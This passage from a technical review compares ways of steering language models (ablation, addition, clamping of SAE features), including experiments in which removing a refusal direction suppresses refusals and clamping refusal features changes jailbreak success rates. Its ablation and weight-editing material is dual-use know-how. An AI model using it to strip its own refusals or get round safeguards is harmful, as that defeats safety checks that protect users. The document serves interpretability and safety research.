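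Emotional tone was much harder to remove. Dang and Ngo ablated last-layer directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear. Across 36 combinations of model, emotion and method, the emotion a judge detected changed by only 2.9 points on average. At three times the strength, ablating even their corrected direction lowered the detected emotion by 19 points, although it removed 60% of the words associated with that emotion. Ablation at this strength also rewrote more than half of the answers to unrelated questions. The anger direction mostly affected closing quotation marks, as in shouted dialogue, and after its removal the anger appeared in the narration instead.

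Their explanation is that a few tokens often determine whether a model refuses, while emotion is spread over a whole text. An edit that blocks those tokens can stop a refusal and leave most other text unchanged. If they are right, refusal is an unusually favourable test for ablation, at least at the last layer.

*SteeringSafety* compares the forms on two other targets: reducing hallucination (claims that are unsupported or contradict the source) and social bias. The table shows its ratios of effect to side effects, where a negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse. CAA (contrastive activation addition) adds a difference in means calculated from multiple-choice prompts. PCA and LAT add directions found by other methods.

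| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Hallucination: Llama | Hallucination: Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Bias: Llama | Bias: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

For hallucination, at least one additive method did better than ablation on every model, though most of the ratios were poor. For bias, LAT did best on Gemma and Qwen, and ablation on Llama. Ablation's clear lead on refusal therefore doesn't carry over to these behaviours.

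But the methods that beat ablation on bias also used a different direction, so their advantage may not come from the form of the edit. CAA is the closest match to ablation, since it also uses a difference in means. Ablation had a better ratio than CAA on bias in all three models, but a worse one on hallucination in two of the three. The two methods still differ in the prompts used to find the direction, the tokens they edit and the number of layers.

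## What happens when a component or feature is clamped?

"Clamping" can mean setting an activation's component along a direction to a chosen value, or setting the value of a single feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The best-known experiments clamp SAE features, and their results are poor. In a comparison covering 500 concepts, clamping SAE features steered worse than adding them. In another study, clamping a refusal feature made a model much safer but badly damaged its arithmetic and general knowledge. However, both experiments mostly set features far above their usual values, so they are weak evidence against clamping to a typical value.

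### How an SAE reads and writes a feature

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $v$ into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero for any one token. The decoder adds up the active features to reconstruct the activation:

$$z_f = \sigma(w_f^\top v + b_f), \qquad \hat v = b_0 + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $z_f$ is the value of feature $f$, and $\sigma$ sets weak readings to zero. The encoder reads the feature with the vector $w_f$ and the constant $b_f$, and the decoder writes it along the direction $d_f$. The constant $b_0$ is the same for every input.

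The reading vector and the writing direction differ because features overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that reading along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are active on the same input. A good encoder has to discount those overlapping features.

Suppose formality has the direction (0.6, 0.8), as before, and politeness has the direction (1, 0). A sentence with 3 units of politeness and no formality has the activation (3, 0). Its component along the formality direction is 1.8, even though the sentence has no formality. Reading with the vector (0, 1.25) instead gives 0 for this sentence and 1 for each unit of formality. The SAE should therefore read formality with (0, 1.25) but write it along (0.6, 0.8).

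A linear reading can perfectly separate two features in two dimensions. It can't do so when there are more features than dimensions, which is why the encoder needs $\sigma$. Shi and colleagues describe two rarely active features that share a single dimension, where one pushes the value along it up and the other pushes it down. A function that replaces negative readings with zero can recover each feature almost perfectly, while any linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

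The distinction between a component and a feature matters for clamping. For example, a sentence with 3 units of politeness and 2 of formality has the activation (4.2, 1.6). Its component along the formality direction is 3.8, but its formality feature is 2.

| Edit | Amount added along (0.6, 0.8) | New component | New feature value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the component to 5 | 1.2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Clamp the feature to 5 | 3 | 6.8 | 5 |

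Because the formality and politeness directions overlap, the component along the formality direction includes a contribution from politeness, so clamping the component adds too little formality. Clamping the feature avoids this error by leaving the contribution from politeness in place. LEACE is similar to feature clamping in that it moves activations along one vector by an amount it calculates with another.

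A feature that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features chosen by their published descriptions with features chosen for how well they detected each concept in labelled examples. The features chosen for detection had a much higher average AUROC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one), at 0.92 compared with 0.70. But their steering score was slightly lower, at 0.157 compared with 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2.

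### Putting the edited activation back

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. The difference is the reconstruction error, $e = v - \hat v$. If we clamp feature $f$ to $k$ and decode, the reconstruction changes by $(k - z_f)\,d_f$. Adding the original error back then gives

$$v' = \hat v + (k - z_f)\,d_f + e = v + (k - z_f)\,d_f$$

All the other features cancel out, including any that the SAE reconstructed badly. Clamping a feature is therefore the same as adding its decoder direction with a strength that depends on the input. If the feature is inactive ($z_f = 0$), clamping it to $k$ adds $k\,d_f$.

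Leaving out the error changes the edit to $v - e + (k - z_f)\,d_f$. The activation then changes even if $k$ equals the feature's existing value, because the model loses everything that the SAE failed to capture. Any comparison with addition would mix the effect of the clamp with that of a faulty reconstruction.

If the SAE captures only part of a concept, the rest is in the error $e$, so setting the feature to zero and adding $e$ back does not fully remove the concept.

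In the most famous example of feature clamping, Anthropic's researchers clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). This showed that an SAE feature can control behaviour, though the clamp set the feature far above its normal range, to a value that even text about the bridge had never produced.

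### Clamping against addition

Wu and colleagues tested both forms on two layers each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they asked the steered model to respond to ten ordinary instructions. A language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. They chose the best strength for each concept using half of the instructions and reported the scores on the other half.

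The table shows overall scores, with averages calculated from the four columns. "Upward only" is the one-sided clamp described earlier as a floor, which never lowers a feature.

| Edit | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.093 |
| Clamping, upward only | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

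Addition scored higher than clamping in every column. But clamping scored about twice as high on the 9B model as on the 2B model, while addition's scores hardly changed. At layer 31, clamping nearly matched addition, winning 49% of the comparisons when a tie counted as half a win. (Wu and colleagues print an average of 0.088 for ordinary clamping, which doesn't match their four scores.)

This improvement may come from a better match between the SAE and the model rather than from model size. For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs trained on the base model, because none were available for the chat version. For the 9B model, they used SAEs made for the chat version. Addition uses only the decoder direction, but clamping also depends on the encoder reading the feature correctly on every token, so a mismatch could harm clamping more.

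All of these scores are low. Adding a difference in means scored 0.239 on average, and a prompt asking for the concept scored 0.894. The choice of feature seems to matter more than the choice between adding and clamping. Bao and colleagues cite a later score of 0.546 for SAE steering at layer 20 of the 9B model, from work that selected features more carefully. That is 0.355 above the original score for addition, whereas addition and clamping differed by 0.065 at that layer.

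### Two odd results

Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between ordinary and upward-only clamping. The strengths they tested largely explain this. They set each feature to between 0.4 and 100 times its maximum recorded value, and 12 of the 14 targets were above that maximum. Ordinary clamping lowers a feature only when it is above the target, so at those 12 strengths the two clamps should be the same operation. The gap at layer 31, 0.120 against 0.090, is larger than this explanation implies. It could be noise in the sampled replies, or some features may have exceeded their recorded maximum.

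Wu and colleagues also report that small clamp values acted much like large ones. Both put more of the concept into the replies and made them follow the instruction less well. They call this trend odd and don't explain it. The formula above predicts almost no change when an inactive feature is clamped to a small value.

The clamp may have used the wrong readings for inactive features. Wu and colleagues' published clamping formula uses only the encoder's weights and leaves out $\sigma$ and the constant. This may be shorthand, but if their code did the same, an inactive feature could have a reading of −40 rather than 0, and clamping it to 2 would add 42 units instead of 2. Even the smallest target would then produce a strong push, which could also explain why clamping did worse than addition. Checking the average size of the push at each strength would show whether this happened.

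The gap between addition and clamping is surprising unless some such problem explains it, because the two make identical edits wherever the feature is inactive, and a sparse feature is inactive on most tokens. Where the feature is already active, clamping adds less.

### Clamping a refusal feature

A second experiment measured how clamping affects the rest of a model's behaviour. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse harmful requests more often. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the output of the model's sixth layer, with at most 32 features active on any token. They then looked for features that were active while the model refused a request, and tested 52 of them by clamping each to 12. The main experiments used the feature that increased refusals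 the most, and added the SAE's reconstruction error back after each edit.

The table compares two clamp values with the unedited model and with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. In the first three columns, a good result is a model that refuses more harmful requests and has a lower attack success rate without refusing harmless requests. The attacks were conversations of up to ten turns in which another model worked towards a harmful request.

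| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58% | 56% | 6% | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 70% | 29% | 18% | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
| Clamp to 10 | 91% | 43% | 41% | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Clamp to 12 | 96% | 33% | 68% | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

Clamping made the model safer by both measures but considerably less useful. The increase from 10 to 12 was especially damaging. It raised refusals of harmful requests by only 5 percentage points, but it raised refusals of harmless ones by 28 and halved the score on GSM8K. The harmless requests in this test included role-play prompts that resemble attacks. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 22% to 36% and then 46%. The system prompt did worse on XSTest, with 55% refused.

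The model scored lower on the benchmarks because it gave more wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals among its answers and found none. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the model chose option C far too often. Scores fell in every subject area, including mathematics.

When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a feature that made the model write about Western philosophy, some benchmark scores fell even further than with the refusal feature, so the damage isn't specific to refusal. In one reply, the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The trade-off also appeared in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, where clamping refusal features to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80% but lowered GSM8K from 78.9 to 60.7 and MMLU from 68.0 to 59.1.

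Clamping another feature in Phi-3 Mini to 12 had a milder effect. The model refused 79% of harmful requests and 19% of harmless ones, and scored 76.9 on GSM8K. With both features clamped to 12, it refused 90% of harmless requests and scored only 8.3 on GSM8K.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't test addition with these features, so we can't attribute the damage to clamping in particular. Additive steering can do just as much harm. Bao and colleagues trained vectors for a different purpose, to bring a concept into a model's replies. When they added these vectors at every token, arithmetic accuracy on a small version of GSM8K fell from 79% to 11% in Gemma-2-2B and from 93% to 9% in Gemma-2-9B.

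### Lower clamp values

Clamping did much less damage at lower values. O'Brien and colleagues clamped the same two refusal features together to 4, 5 and 6, and tested the model against attacks that append an automatically optimised string of text to a harmful request.

| Clamp value | Attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 53.8% | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 13.0% | 65.8 | 84.5 |
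| 5 | 8.0% | 64.2 | 83.7 |
| 6 | 3.3% | 61.7 | 81.7 |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these strings work by suppressing the model's refusal features. Clamping suits this problem because it sets a feature to the same value however far the attack has lowered it, whereas with addition the final value would still depend on the attack. However, the attacker had optimised the strings against the unedited model, and a string optimised against the clamped model might work better.

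Clamping to low values also failed against a different attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary language. That attack succeeded 91% of the time on the unedited model, 87% with one feature clamped to 4 and 10% with it clamped to 12. These requests may work without suppressing the feature. If so, blocking them would require clamping the feature well above its ordinary level, which has the side effects shown earlier.

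The damage also grows faster than the displacement rule alone would suggest. Clamping the feature to 12 instead of 10 increases the squared displacement by 44% on tokens where the feature is inactive (144/100 = 1.44), but the drop in the GSM8K score nearly quadrupled, from 12.5 points to 46.9. This fits the earlier evidence that later layers can absorb small perturbations but not large ones.

### The sign problem

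Clamping a feature to a fixed value can raise it in some texts and lower it in others. If we clamp a feature to 5, it rises by 5 where it was 0 and falls by 3 where it was 8. Someone using the clamp to amplify a behaviour would therefore weaken it in the texts that show it most strongly.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition because of these sign flips. The study tries to predict, before any steering, which SAE features will have consistent effects and disturb few other features. It measures consistency as the cosine similarity between the change in the model's token scores in each text and the average change over all the texts.

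Suppose that raising a feature by one unit changes the token scores by the same vector $g$ in every text. This feature is perfectly consistent. Now clamp it to 5 in three texts where its values are 0, 0 and 8:

| Feature value before | Change in the feature | Change in token scores | Cosine with the average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | $5g$ | 1 |
| 0 | +5 | $5g$ | 1 |
| 8 | −3 | $-3g$ | −1 |

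The average cosine is only 1/3, so the feature looks unreliable even though only the clamp is inconsistent. Adding 1 unit in each text gives a cosine of 1. Duan deliberately included texts that activated each feature strongly and texts that didn't activate it at all, and a clamp would cause the most confusion with this mix. The argument is about sound measurement. The study doesn't test clamping, so it doesn't show that clamping steers worse.

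Addition fixes the sign of the edit but doesn't guarantee a consistent effect, because later layers may respond to it differently in different texts. Duan found that consistency also varied between features and was partly predictable. In GPT-2-small, features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features than those predicted to be messy. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features predicted to be clean also disturbed fewer other features, but their effects were no more consistent.

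Clamping can avoid sign flips in two ways. An upward-only clamp leaves features above the target unchanged, which suits amplifying a behaviour. A target above the feature's natural maximum also prevents flips, but it requires a large push on every token. Wu and colleagues used such targets for most of their tests, so sign flips are unlikely to explain why clamping did badly there. Standardised control, as Marshall and colleagues define it, needs sign flips because it requires lowering the behaviour in some prompts and raising it in others.

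### Why didn't the clamps stay gentle?

According to the displacement rule, clamping disturbs ordinary text least when the target is the average value. For an SAE feature, that average is close to zero. Suppose a feature has a value of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and its decoder direction has length 1. Its average is 0.05, and the mean squared displacements are as follows:

| Edit | Inactive tokens move by | Active tokens move by | Mean squared displacement |
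|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 0 | 24.75 |
| Add 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Clamp to 50 | 50 | 45 | 2,495 |

A value of 5 is typical where the feature is active, but the feature is inactive on most tokens, so clamping it to 5 on every token is almost the same as adding 5 to it. Clamping to ten times the maximum, as in the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, displaces activations about a hundred times as much by this measure. The theory therefore predicts little damage from switching a rare feature off and a great deal from holding it at a high value on every token.

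A component along a direction differs from an SAE feature because it usually varies around some average on every token. Clamping it to that average only removes the variation. In the experiment by Meek and colleagues, capping a component in this way did no clear harm to problem-solving, so the poor results for SAE features shouldn't be extended to components.

Displacement may also fail to capture a harm specific to clamping. A feature normally switches on and off within a text. For example, a bridge feature activates at a mention of a bridge and may be inactive in the next clause. Clamping the feature on every token replaces this pattern with a constant, so later layers lose information about which tokens the concept applies to. Addition raises the activation on every token by the same amount, which preserves the differences between tokens. If the model uses those differences, clamping should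 do more harm than addition at the same average displacement, but none of these experiments tests that.

The form of the edit may not be the cause, since Bao and colleagues found no essential difference between addition and clamping when they trained vectors for each. They also found that the way strength is handled during training matters a great deal. On the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, vectors trained with the strength fixed at 1 scored 0.072 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.024 on Gemma-2-9B, even when the best strength was chosen for each concept afterwards. Learning the strength along with the direction raised the scores to 0.736 and 0.821. Both versions used addition, so a poor training set-up can make an otherwise effective form of edit perform badly.

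It is still unclear how well clamping would work if it were applied only where the behaviour was wanted. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a classifier to choose which prompts to clamp the refusal feature on, so that the model could answer harmless questions unedited. If the classifier flagged 2% of ordinary prompts of similar length, the average displacement on ordinary text would fall to about a fiftieth of what it is when every prompt is clamped. Clamping to 12 would still be a poor choice for the wrongly flagged prompts, because it would do as much damage on them as before.

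## How can the forms be compared fairly?

A fair comparison applies each form with the same direction, at the same layer and tokens, and at strengths that change the target behaviour equally. If the strengths aren't matched, an edit may seem to have fewer side effects only because it is weaker. Recent comparisons of steering methods have begun to account for strength, but they also vary the direction, the layers or the tokens, and those choices can matter far more than the form.

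### Why one setting per method misleads

A stronger edit usually has more target effect and more side effects. For small edits, the target effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength, while KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength. Suppose method A makes a model's writing 10 points more formal and lowers its benchmark score by 4 points, while method B adds 5 points of formality and lowers the score by 2. If the drop in benchmark score follows the same pattern as KL divergence, running A at half strength would match B's gain in formality but lower the score by only 1 point.

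Dividing the gain by the loss doesn't solve the problem. A and B both have a ratio of 2.5 at the original settings, but A's ratio is 5 at half strength. Ratios like those in *SteeringSafety* are therefore higher at weak settings whenever damage grows faster than the target effect.

Running each method at many strengths and plotting its side effects against its target effect is a safer way to compare them. At any level of target effect, the method with the lower curve has smaller side effects. If two curves cross, the better choice depends on how strongly we want to change the behaviour.

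### Twenty-three methods on two models

Yang and colleagues built a test suite called SteerScope to make this kind of comparison. The task was to bring a given concept into ordinary replies. They scored the concept from 0 to 2, as in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, and ran most of the activation methods at 14 strengths.

Eleven of SteerScope's 15 metrics measure side effects, including lost fluency, mathematical errors, social bias and refusals of harmless requests. The combined score is the average of the losses after each is divided by its metric's range, so 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

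A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, edits every layer along learned directions and adjusts the strength for each token. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The table shows results for four methods in a smaller test of 50 concepts on the 2B model. All three columns use scales from 0 to 2.

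| Method | Concept score gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Adding the difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR has a larger target effect than the prompt but also more side effects, so neither is better on both measures. Adding the difference in means is worse than the prompt in every column. No activation method, at any strength on either model, beat the prompt on target effect without causing more side effects.

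That result depends partly on the weight given to each side effect. When Yang and colleagues recalculated the combined score with a million random weightings, the prompt remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. With weightings concentrated on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might find an activation method that beats the prompt.

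In the combined score, an improvement on one metric can also cancel a loss on another. Some weak edits improved scores, so a combined score near zero doesn't mean the model's behaviour stayed the same. KL divergence would detect such changes.

Two methods matched on one kind of prompt may still differ in their side effects on another. Adding the difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 both on English prompts and on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but relevance fell by 0.27 on the English prompts and by 0.61 on the others.

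SteerScope compares complete methods, so it can't isolate the effect of the edit's form. A-PSR and the difference in means use different directions, edit different numbers of layers and set their strength differently. Its 23 methods don't include directional ablation, clamping or ACE, although LoReFT is closely related to clamping.

### How far can addition go?

Raj studied only additive steering, using it to turn seven behaviours up and down in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. This gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of change. For each combination, Raj first chose the layer by its effect on the behaviour, then looked for the strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping losses on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then tested the chosen setting on new questions without adjusting it.

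On new questions, steering kept its effect on the target answer more reliably than it stayed within the capability limit. Across the 109 distinct settings that Raj selected, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.5 percentage points on the selection questions and 12.4 on the new ones. With the 1-point limit, only 24 of the 56 combinations had a usable strength above zero. On new questions, 23 of those 24 still changed the behaviour, but only nine stayed within the limit.

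Some settings that failed the 1-point limit may not have caused real damage. A setting passed only if its whole confidence interval stayed within the limit. If an edit changes 5% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the 95% interval extends about 1.1 points either side of zero, so the edit would fail despite causing no net loss.

Staying within the 3-point limit on the three benchmarks also didn't protect other abilities. At the chosen settings, GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K result is uncertain because Raj used only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop. Still, two forms with equal losses on multiple-choice questions could differ considerably in how much they damage arithmetic.

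It is also hard to say when two edits have equal target effects. Raj had chosen the strengths using questions with two possible answers. When the models wrote free replies instead, a judge scored the behaviour from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unedited | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

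Only sycophancy moved the intended way in both directions. A comparison meant for free text should therefore match the forms on free text.

### Three controls for additive steering

If a vector changes a behaviour, a similar push in another direction might have done the same. Raj tested this by comparing each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control vector, using 20 of each kind.

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the chosen one. If the random vector changed the model's behaviour as much as the chosen vector, the size of the edit would explain the result. However, two vectors of equal length can disrupt the model to very different degrees, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others.

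The second kind of control uses shuffled labels. Each pair has one example with the behaviour and one without it, and Raj swapped the two with probability one half. He then averaged the differences and rescaled the result to the original length. This keeps the examples and the procedure but removes the link between the labels and the behaviour.

The third control uses a random direction that disrupts unrelated text about as much as the real vector does. Raj adjusted the random direction's strength until the KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours was within 10% of what the real vector caused. This worked in 94.7% of attempts. If the real vector still changes the target behaviour more than the random direction does, general disruption can't easily explain the difference.

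The table gives averages over the 109 settings, calculated from the results for each model. The last column counts the settings where the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls, which means it beat nearly all of them.

| Vector | Average target effect | Settings where the real vector clearly won |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.124 | – |
| Equal length | 0.001 | 105 (96%) |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 (72%) |
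| Equal KL divergence | 0.003 | 92 (84%) |

The shuffled vectors were probably the hardest to beat because many of them still point partly along the real direction. In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference, shuffling the labels and rescaling gives either the real vector or its opposite. Their effects cancel on average, but about half of the controls would work as well as the real vector. It is therefore harder for the real vector to clearly beat the shuffled ones when the pairs are consistent, even though consistent pairs are a sign of a good direction.

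These controls are good evidence that the target effect depends on the direction. They don't show how much of the damage depends on it, because Raj compared only the target effect. They also cover only addition.

### The direction can matter more than the form

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, compared four ways of finding a vector. They added all four at the same layer of each model, and chose one strength for each by its target effect. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding the difference in means changed scores on four capability benchmarks by at most 1 point, averaged over eight target behaviours. A vector from a linear classifier cost between 5 and 10 points on three of the benchmarks. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, cost between 14 and 20 points on the same three. (Scores on the fourth rose slightly with both.)

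Most of these comparisons are between interventions that changed the target behavior by different amounts. The refusal results for this model happen to be close to a matched comparison, since the difference in means and the classifier vector both raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.65 to 0.77. Capability scores rose by 1.5 points with the difference in means and fell by 11.3 points with the classifier vector.

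The form and the layer were the same, so the gap must come from the direction or the strength. Ding and colleagues tried only widely spaced strengths for the classifier vector, so a weaker setting might have raised refusal almost as much with fewer side effects. They acknowledge that testing one strength per method doesn't capture the whole trade-off.

### So can the choice of tokens

Bao and colleagues trained two versions of their concept vectors. One edited every token of the prompt and the reply, which caused the steep arithmetic losses described earlier. The other edited only the first two and last two tokens of the prompt and affected the reply through attention.

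The table shows accuracy on small versions of the two benchmarks, both for vectors trained with a standard language-modelling objective and for a prompt that asks for the concept.

| Model | Benchmark | Unedited | Steering prompt | Every token | Four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GSM8K | 79.0 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 93.0 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 78.2 |
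| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | 54.0 | 53.7 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 74.0 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU | 74.0 | 63.8 | 41.1 | 58.4 |

Editing only four tokens preserved between 40 and 72 more points of arithmetic accuracy on GSM8K than editing every token, whereas the same researchers found no essential difference between addition and clamping. The gap between four-token and every-token editing is much smaller on MMLU, perhaps because the model only has to choose an answer. On GSM8K it has to write out several steps of working, and editing every token alters all of them.

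Part of this advantage in the Gemma models comes from weaker steering. On the GSM8K prompts, which are about 1,000 tokens long, the 2B model's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency was 0.36 with four tokens edited and 0.66 with every token edited. The 9B model's scores were 0.49 and 0.64.

The Qwen2.5-32B result is better evidence because the four-token version scored higher there, at 1.04 compared with 0.75, and preserved far more accuracy. Even this comparison doesn't completely isolate token position, because Bao and colleagues trained a separate vector for each version and found that the two versions favour different directions.

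In another test, the instructions told the model to avoid the concept. At full trained strength, the every-token version had a worse trade-off between benchmark accuracy and steering than the four-token version, and lowering the every-token version's strength to 80% or 50% was not enough to fix this.

Editing more of the prompt doesn't necessarily help. In a test of Gemma-2-9B on ten concepts with short prompts, editing the whole prompt gave a best concept score of 1.41, compared with 1.14 for editing four tokens. But the best overall score, which also counts relevance and fluency, was lower when the whole prompt was edited (0.71, compared with 0.92).

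### A design that would isolate the form

Once the direction, layer and tokens are the same, we need only two main curves. One comes from adding different amounts $c$, and the other from clamping the component to different values $k$. The clamping curve includes ablation ($k = 0$) and ACE at strength 0 ($k = u^\top\mu_0$). Weaker versions of any clamp move the component only part of the way:

$$v' = v + \lambda\,(k - u^\top v)\,u$$

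With $\lambda = 1$ this is the full clamp, and with $k = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ it removes half of the component.

The method for choosing the direction and layer should not favour either form. The filter used by Arditi and colleagues favoured ablation. A neutral alternative is to choose the pair that best separates new examples of the two classes, without running either edit.

For each clamp, we would find how much of the direction to add to get the same target effect on one set of prompts, and compare the side effects on another set. Judges should score free text and count incoherent replies separately.

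Results for inputs with and without the concept should also be reported separately. Suppose a clamp moves activations by 5 on inputs with the concept and by 1 on the rest, while addition moves them by 4 on every input. The mean squared displacement for addition is always 16, but for the clamp it is 3.4 if 10% of the test inputs have the concept and 22.6 if 90% do. A single average could therefore make either form appear to change activations less, depending on the mix of inputs.

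Each form also needs its own random-direction control. Adding 10 units along a random direction moves every activation by 10, but ablating a random direction usually moves an activation much less, because its component along that direction is small. For an activation of length 100 with 4,096 entries, a typical component is about 1.6. If the activation's component along the chosen direction is 20, ablating a random direction is a much smaller edit, so it would make ablation in general look harmless.

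A better control moves each activation as far as the real edit does, but along a random unit vector $w$:

$$v'_{\text{control}} = v + \delta(v)\,w$$

Here $\delta(v)$ is the change the real edit makes to the component, which is $c$ for addition and $k - u^\top v$ for a full clamp. Any extra damage from the real edit then comes from its direction rather than its size. Raj matched on KL divergence, which suits a test of the target effect, but in this comparison it would make one of the side effects equal by construction.

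Existing studies meet parts of this design:

| Part of the design | A study that comes close | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, layer and tokens | Dang and Ngo, for ablation and ACE | Addition, and layers before the last |
| Whole curves | Yang and colleagues | Ablation, clamping and ACE |
| Equal target effect | Meek and colleagues, for a cap and addition | Enough runs to tell the two apart |
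| Separate results with and without the concept | Dang and Ngo, for harmful and harmless requests | Equal target effect |
| Random-direction controls | Raj, for addition | Side effects, and the other forms |

Meek and colleagues used 60 runs per setting, which was too few to tell capping from addition on ordinary problems, where the scores were 5 points apart. They would need about 1,200 independent runs per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Testing both edits on the same problems could reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between problems would then cancel out.

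## When can an intervention be written into the weights exactly?

We can write directional ablation into a model's weights exactly if it acts on every token, after every block that writes to the residual stream. We can do the same for addition if the model has a bias term at the right point. Ablating at a single layer, or only on some inputs, generally needs a hook. "Exactly" means that, apart from rounding, the edited model computes the same activations as the hooked model on every text.

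### The proof for ablation

Only a few parts of a transformer write to the residual stream. The embedding matrix supplies each token's starting vector. Each attention block and each MLP then multiplies an internal vector $t$ by an output matrix $W$ and adds the product to the stream. Some models also add an output bias $b$, a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the input, and older models such as GPT-2 add a positional embedding at the start. A block therefore turns the activation $v_{\text{pre}}$ into

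$$v = v_{\text{pre}} + Wt + b$$

Weight orthogonalisation removes the direction from everything these parts can write:

$$W' = W - uu^\top W, \qquad b' = b - uu^\top b$$

Every column of $W'$ is orthogonal to $u$, so $W't$ has no component along $u$ for any $t$. The component along $u$ is also removed from each embedding vector.

Arditi and colleagues prove that this equals ablation with a hook. The hook subtracts the projection after the block has written, which gives

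$$v' = (v_{\text{pre}} - uu^\top v_{\text{pre}}) + W't + b'$$

The bracket contains everything that earlier parts of the model wrote, minus its projection. If $u^\top v_{\text{pre}} = 0$, the bracket is just $v_{\text{pre}}$, and

$$v' = v_{\text{pre}} + W't + b'$$

The model with edited weights computes exactly this.

The proof requires the activation entering each block to have a component of zero along the chosen direction. Ablating everywhere guarantees this. The first block receives an orthogonalised embedding, which has a component of zero. The block's output then does too, and that output is the second block's input, so the same holds for each block up to the last.

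The two models must also feed the same $t$ to each output matrix. They do, because each block computes $t$ from the stream, and the two streams have matched up to that point. The streams have to match at every token, since attention reads earlier tokens.

The hook must act after each attention block as well as after each MLP, as in the experiments of Arditi and colleagues. With only one hook at the end of each layer, the MLP would read whatever the attention block had just written along the direction.

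### A check in two dimensions

Suppose the direction is again (0.6, 0.8), a token has the embedding (5, 0), and the model has a single block. The block adds the two entries of the activation to get $t$, then writes $t$ times (2, 1). The vector (2, 1) has a component of 2 along the direction, so orthogonalising it leaves (0.8, −0.6).

| Step | With a hook | With edited weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting activation | (3.2, −2.4) | (3.2, −2.4) |
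| $t$ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The block writes | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Sum | (4.8, −1.6) | (3.84, −2.88) |
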